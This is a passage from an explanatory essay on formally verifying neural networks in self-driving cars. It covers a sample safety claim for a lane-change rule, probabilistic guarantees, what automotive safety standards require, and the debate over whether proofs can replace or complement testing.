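When the condition fails, the car needs a fallback, such as stopping in a safe place or asking a human supervisor for help. The car may break a minor rule to keep an important one, for instance by stopping in a no-parking zone. Fremont and colleagues call for design tools that also let engineers reason about what the fallback guarantees.

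### A model claim for the lane-change rule

A useful "best effort" claim lists these conditions next to the result. Suppose a developer wanted to use the largest network from the fortiss study, with four hidden layers of 60 ReLUs. The claim could look like this:

| Part of the claim | Entry |
|---|---|
| Network | Highway motion predictor, 4 × 60 ReLUs, with a checksum of its file |
| Input set | All values of the 84 inputs within the attached ranges that describe a vehicle on the left |
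| Rule | The mean leftward speed is at most 3 m/s |
| Verdict | Proved for the exact network, in 11,060 seconds |
| Still undecided | The largest mean speed that the network can suggest |
| Evidence for the verdict | Name and version of the solver, and a certificate if it can produce one |
| Assumptions | The sensors report the vehicle on the left; the car acts on the mean; rounding adds no more than 0.001 m/s |
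| Not covered | Moves to the right, inputs outside the ranges, collisions over time, and whether the network drives well |

The developer may claim that this version of the network, when running in the car, never outputs a mean leftward speed above 3.001 m/s if the sensors report a vehicle on the left and the other assumptions hold. The extra 0.001 m/s allows for rounding. An assessor can check whether the network in the car is the one in the proof by comparing their checksums, which are short codes computed from the files. Even a tiny change to the weights would almost certainly change the checksum.

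Cheng and colleagues report the network's size, the rule, the verdict and the running time, but they don't list the input ranges or give evidence about rounding. The developer would have to add these and explain why 3 m/s is an acceptable limit, which looks difficult given how quickly a car would cross into the next lane at that speed.

The claim should come with the results for every other rule the developer tried to prove. If the solver proved seven rules out of ten, found a counterexample to one and left two undecided, an assessor needs to see all ten results, because the seven successes alone would give a misleading picture of the network. The three unproved rules need another kind of evidence or a safeguard in the car, such as a monitor that blocks any suggestion above the limit.

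### Probabilistic guarantees

Some tools replace "no input breaks the rule" with a statement about probability. Suppose the limit for the small network were 1.99 m/s. The network exceeds this in about 0.25% of the square, near the right-hand edge. A tester who draws 300 input pairs at random has a 47% chance of finding no violation. If the tester finds none, the $3/r$ rule allows the claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of randomly drawn pairs exceed the limit. That claim would be true even though some inputs break the rule.

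The claim also depends on how the tester draws the inputs. Pairs spread evenly over the square may be very different from what a car meets on the road. Drawing from recorded traffic solves this for similar traffic, but the result may not hold in another country or season.

NNV's mode for large networks gives a probabilistic guarantee of this kind. Kaulen and colleagues report that it uses conformal prediction, a method that sets limits from a sample so that a new case from the same source stays within them with a stated probability. It can handle networks that are too large for a proof, so it is attractive for camera images. Such guarantees don't yet come with certificates, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*. A developer who uses one should replace "proved" in the model claim with the probability, the confidence level and the source of the samples.

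A probabilistic guarantee may be more useful than a proof. A developer would learn more from a well-founded 99.9% guarantee for real camera images than from a proof about tiny changes to one photograph. But a probabilistic guarantee can't rule out the rare failure that formal analysis is meant to find.

### What the standards require

None of the main standards for automated vehicles gives developers general permission to replace tests with formal analysis of a network. The table shows what each standard covers and where formal analysis could fit.

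| Document | Subject | Role of formal analysis |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Hazards caused by malfunctions | A recommended method at the two highest risk levels, alongside tests |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards that remain when nothing has malfunctioned | Possible evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Safety of AI components in road vehicles | Possible evidence in the safety argument for the component |
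| UL 4600 (2023) | Autonomous products as a whole | Possible evidence in the safety case |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) | Robustness of neural networks | The main subject, but without rules for approving vehicles |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Automated lane-keeping systems | No substitute for the required track and road tests |

ISO 26262 leaves the most room for the fortiss proposal. It recommends methods for each level of risk and lets a developer use another method with a written justification. An assessor could therefore accept formal analysis in place of MC/DC for a particular network. The standard also highly recommends requirements-based tests at every level, so the developer would still need to run them or have a good reason to omit them.

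According to Ghalan and colleagues, ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 all assume that engineers can list the ways a component may fail, which is hardest to do for the networks that drive best. The researchers also warn that "certified" in verification research means only that a bound stayed below a limit, not that anyone has approved a vehicle for the road.

UN Regulation No. 157 already applies to systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's attention. It combines tests with an audit of how the manufacturer ensures safety. The UN forum that writes vehicle rules had scheduled a June 2026 vote on a broader regulation for automated driving systems. The draft relies on a safety case, audits, track and road tests, and reports from vehicles in use. A proof about a network could therefore support the safety case but would not replace the tests.

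Aviation provides the clearest precedent for replacing some tests. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets developers of ordinary software meet certain objectives with formal proofs instead of tests. They must still test the program on the computer that will run it, for much the same reason that Szász and colleagues want verifiers to consider the deployed network.

Fremont and colleagues argue that developers need software to help them check whether they comply with existing standards, and that formal methods could provide some of that help.

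### Replacement, complement or distraction

In their proposal, headed "From testing to formal analysis", Cheng and colleagues would drop only coverage criteria such as MC/DC, not all testing. Dropping those criteria loses little, whereas test drives can reveal a missing rule, a bad sensor or a car that never overtakes.

Harald Rueß, one of the eight fortiss researchers, later argued in *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* (2022) that current safety engineering, including ISO 26262, can't support the certification of autonomous systems that keep learning in the real world. Current practice deals with predictable systems in well-defined surroundings and usually relies on a human to take over. He discusses testing, symbolic analysis and monitoring during operation as parts of the analysis that autonomous learning systems need.

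Ghalan and colleagues conclude that formal verification is a "viable complement to simulation". Verifying one network in one condition took a few minutes on a graphics processor, about as long as driving the same case in the simulator. The benefit was the number of conditions it covered. Ten strengths of fog at each of 133 positions give $10^{133}$ combinations, too many for any test programme to drive.

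But their proof also depended on the simulator for its images and for the fitted steering tolerance, which is a good reason to call the method a complement to testing.

Fremont and colleagues combine formal methods with testing more closely. Their toolkit, VerifAI, searches a formally described family of scenarios for cases that violate a rule written in temporal logic. In one study, they simulated a pedestrian who hesitates while crossing in front of a car running a real automated-driving system. More than 1,000 runs produced several dozen violations. They then repeated selected cases on a test track with a robotic dummy and observed several unsafe runs and one collision. The real and simulated results generally agreed, although the car's paths differed considerably.

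The same approach can improve a network. In a study of an aircraft that steers itself on the ground, the search showed that the network performed poorly at certain times of day. The researchers retrained it on a data set of the same size with better coverage of those times, and the failure disappeared. The improvement proves nothing about scenarios the search didn't try. Fremont and colleagues acknowledge that existing proof methods don't scale to systems with complex learned perception.

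Sceptics in the debate about provably safe AI make the more basic objection that a proof is about symbols, and that nobody has a complete set of symbolic rules for traffic, weather and people. At best, they argue, a proof covers a rough approximation of driving over a short period. Self-driving cars are one of their main examples, since companies have invested heavily in them and none comes with a proof that it won't crash. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) is milder in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He favours using formal verification as part of a portfolio, but thinks many papers substantially over-claim.

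Supporters reply that engineers can design a system with a proof in mind, so they don't need to verify arbitrary systems. They add that other engineering disciplines already depend on formal models, which experiments and design rules connect to the physical world. The control envelope for following another car is a small example, since its proof needs only a few facts about brakes and reaction times. The sceptics could answer that the proof fails if one of those facts is wrong, as the braking facts would be on ice.

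Both sides are right about this example, and they disagree mainly about how much to claim. Sceptics accept that proofs about a car's internal models can make it safer. Their objection is strong against a promise that a car will never crash, but much weaker against the model claim above, which states its assumptions. The same objection applies to simulation. Rueß points out that no "digital twin", a detailed computer model of a real system, can match the world exactly. A developer who rejected every result that depends on a model would have to rely on physical tests alone, which can't cover every input.

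A proof's practical value depends on how often its assumptions hold. Engineers can measure how often they do, as Ishii did in simulation for the Autoware controller. Similar measurements on real roads would show a developer how much of the driving a proof covers and where the car needs other protection.
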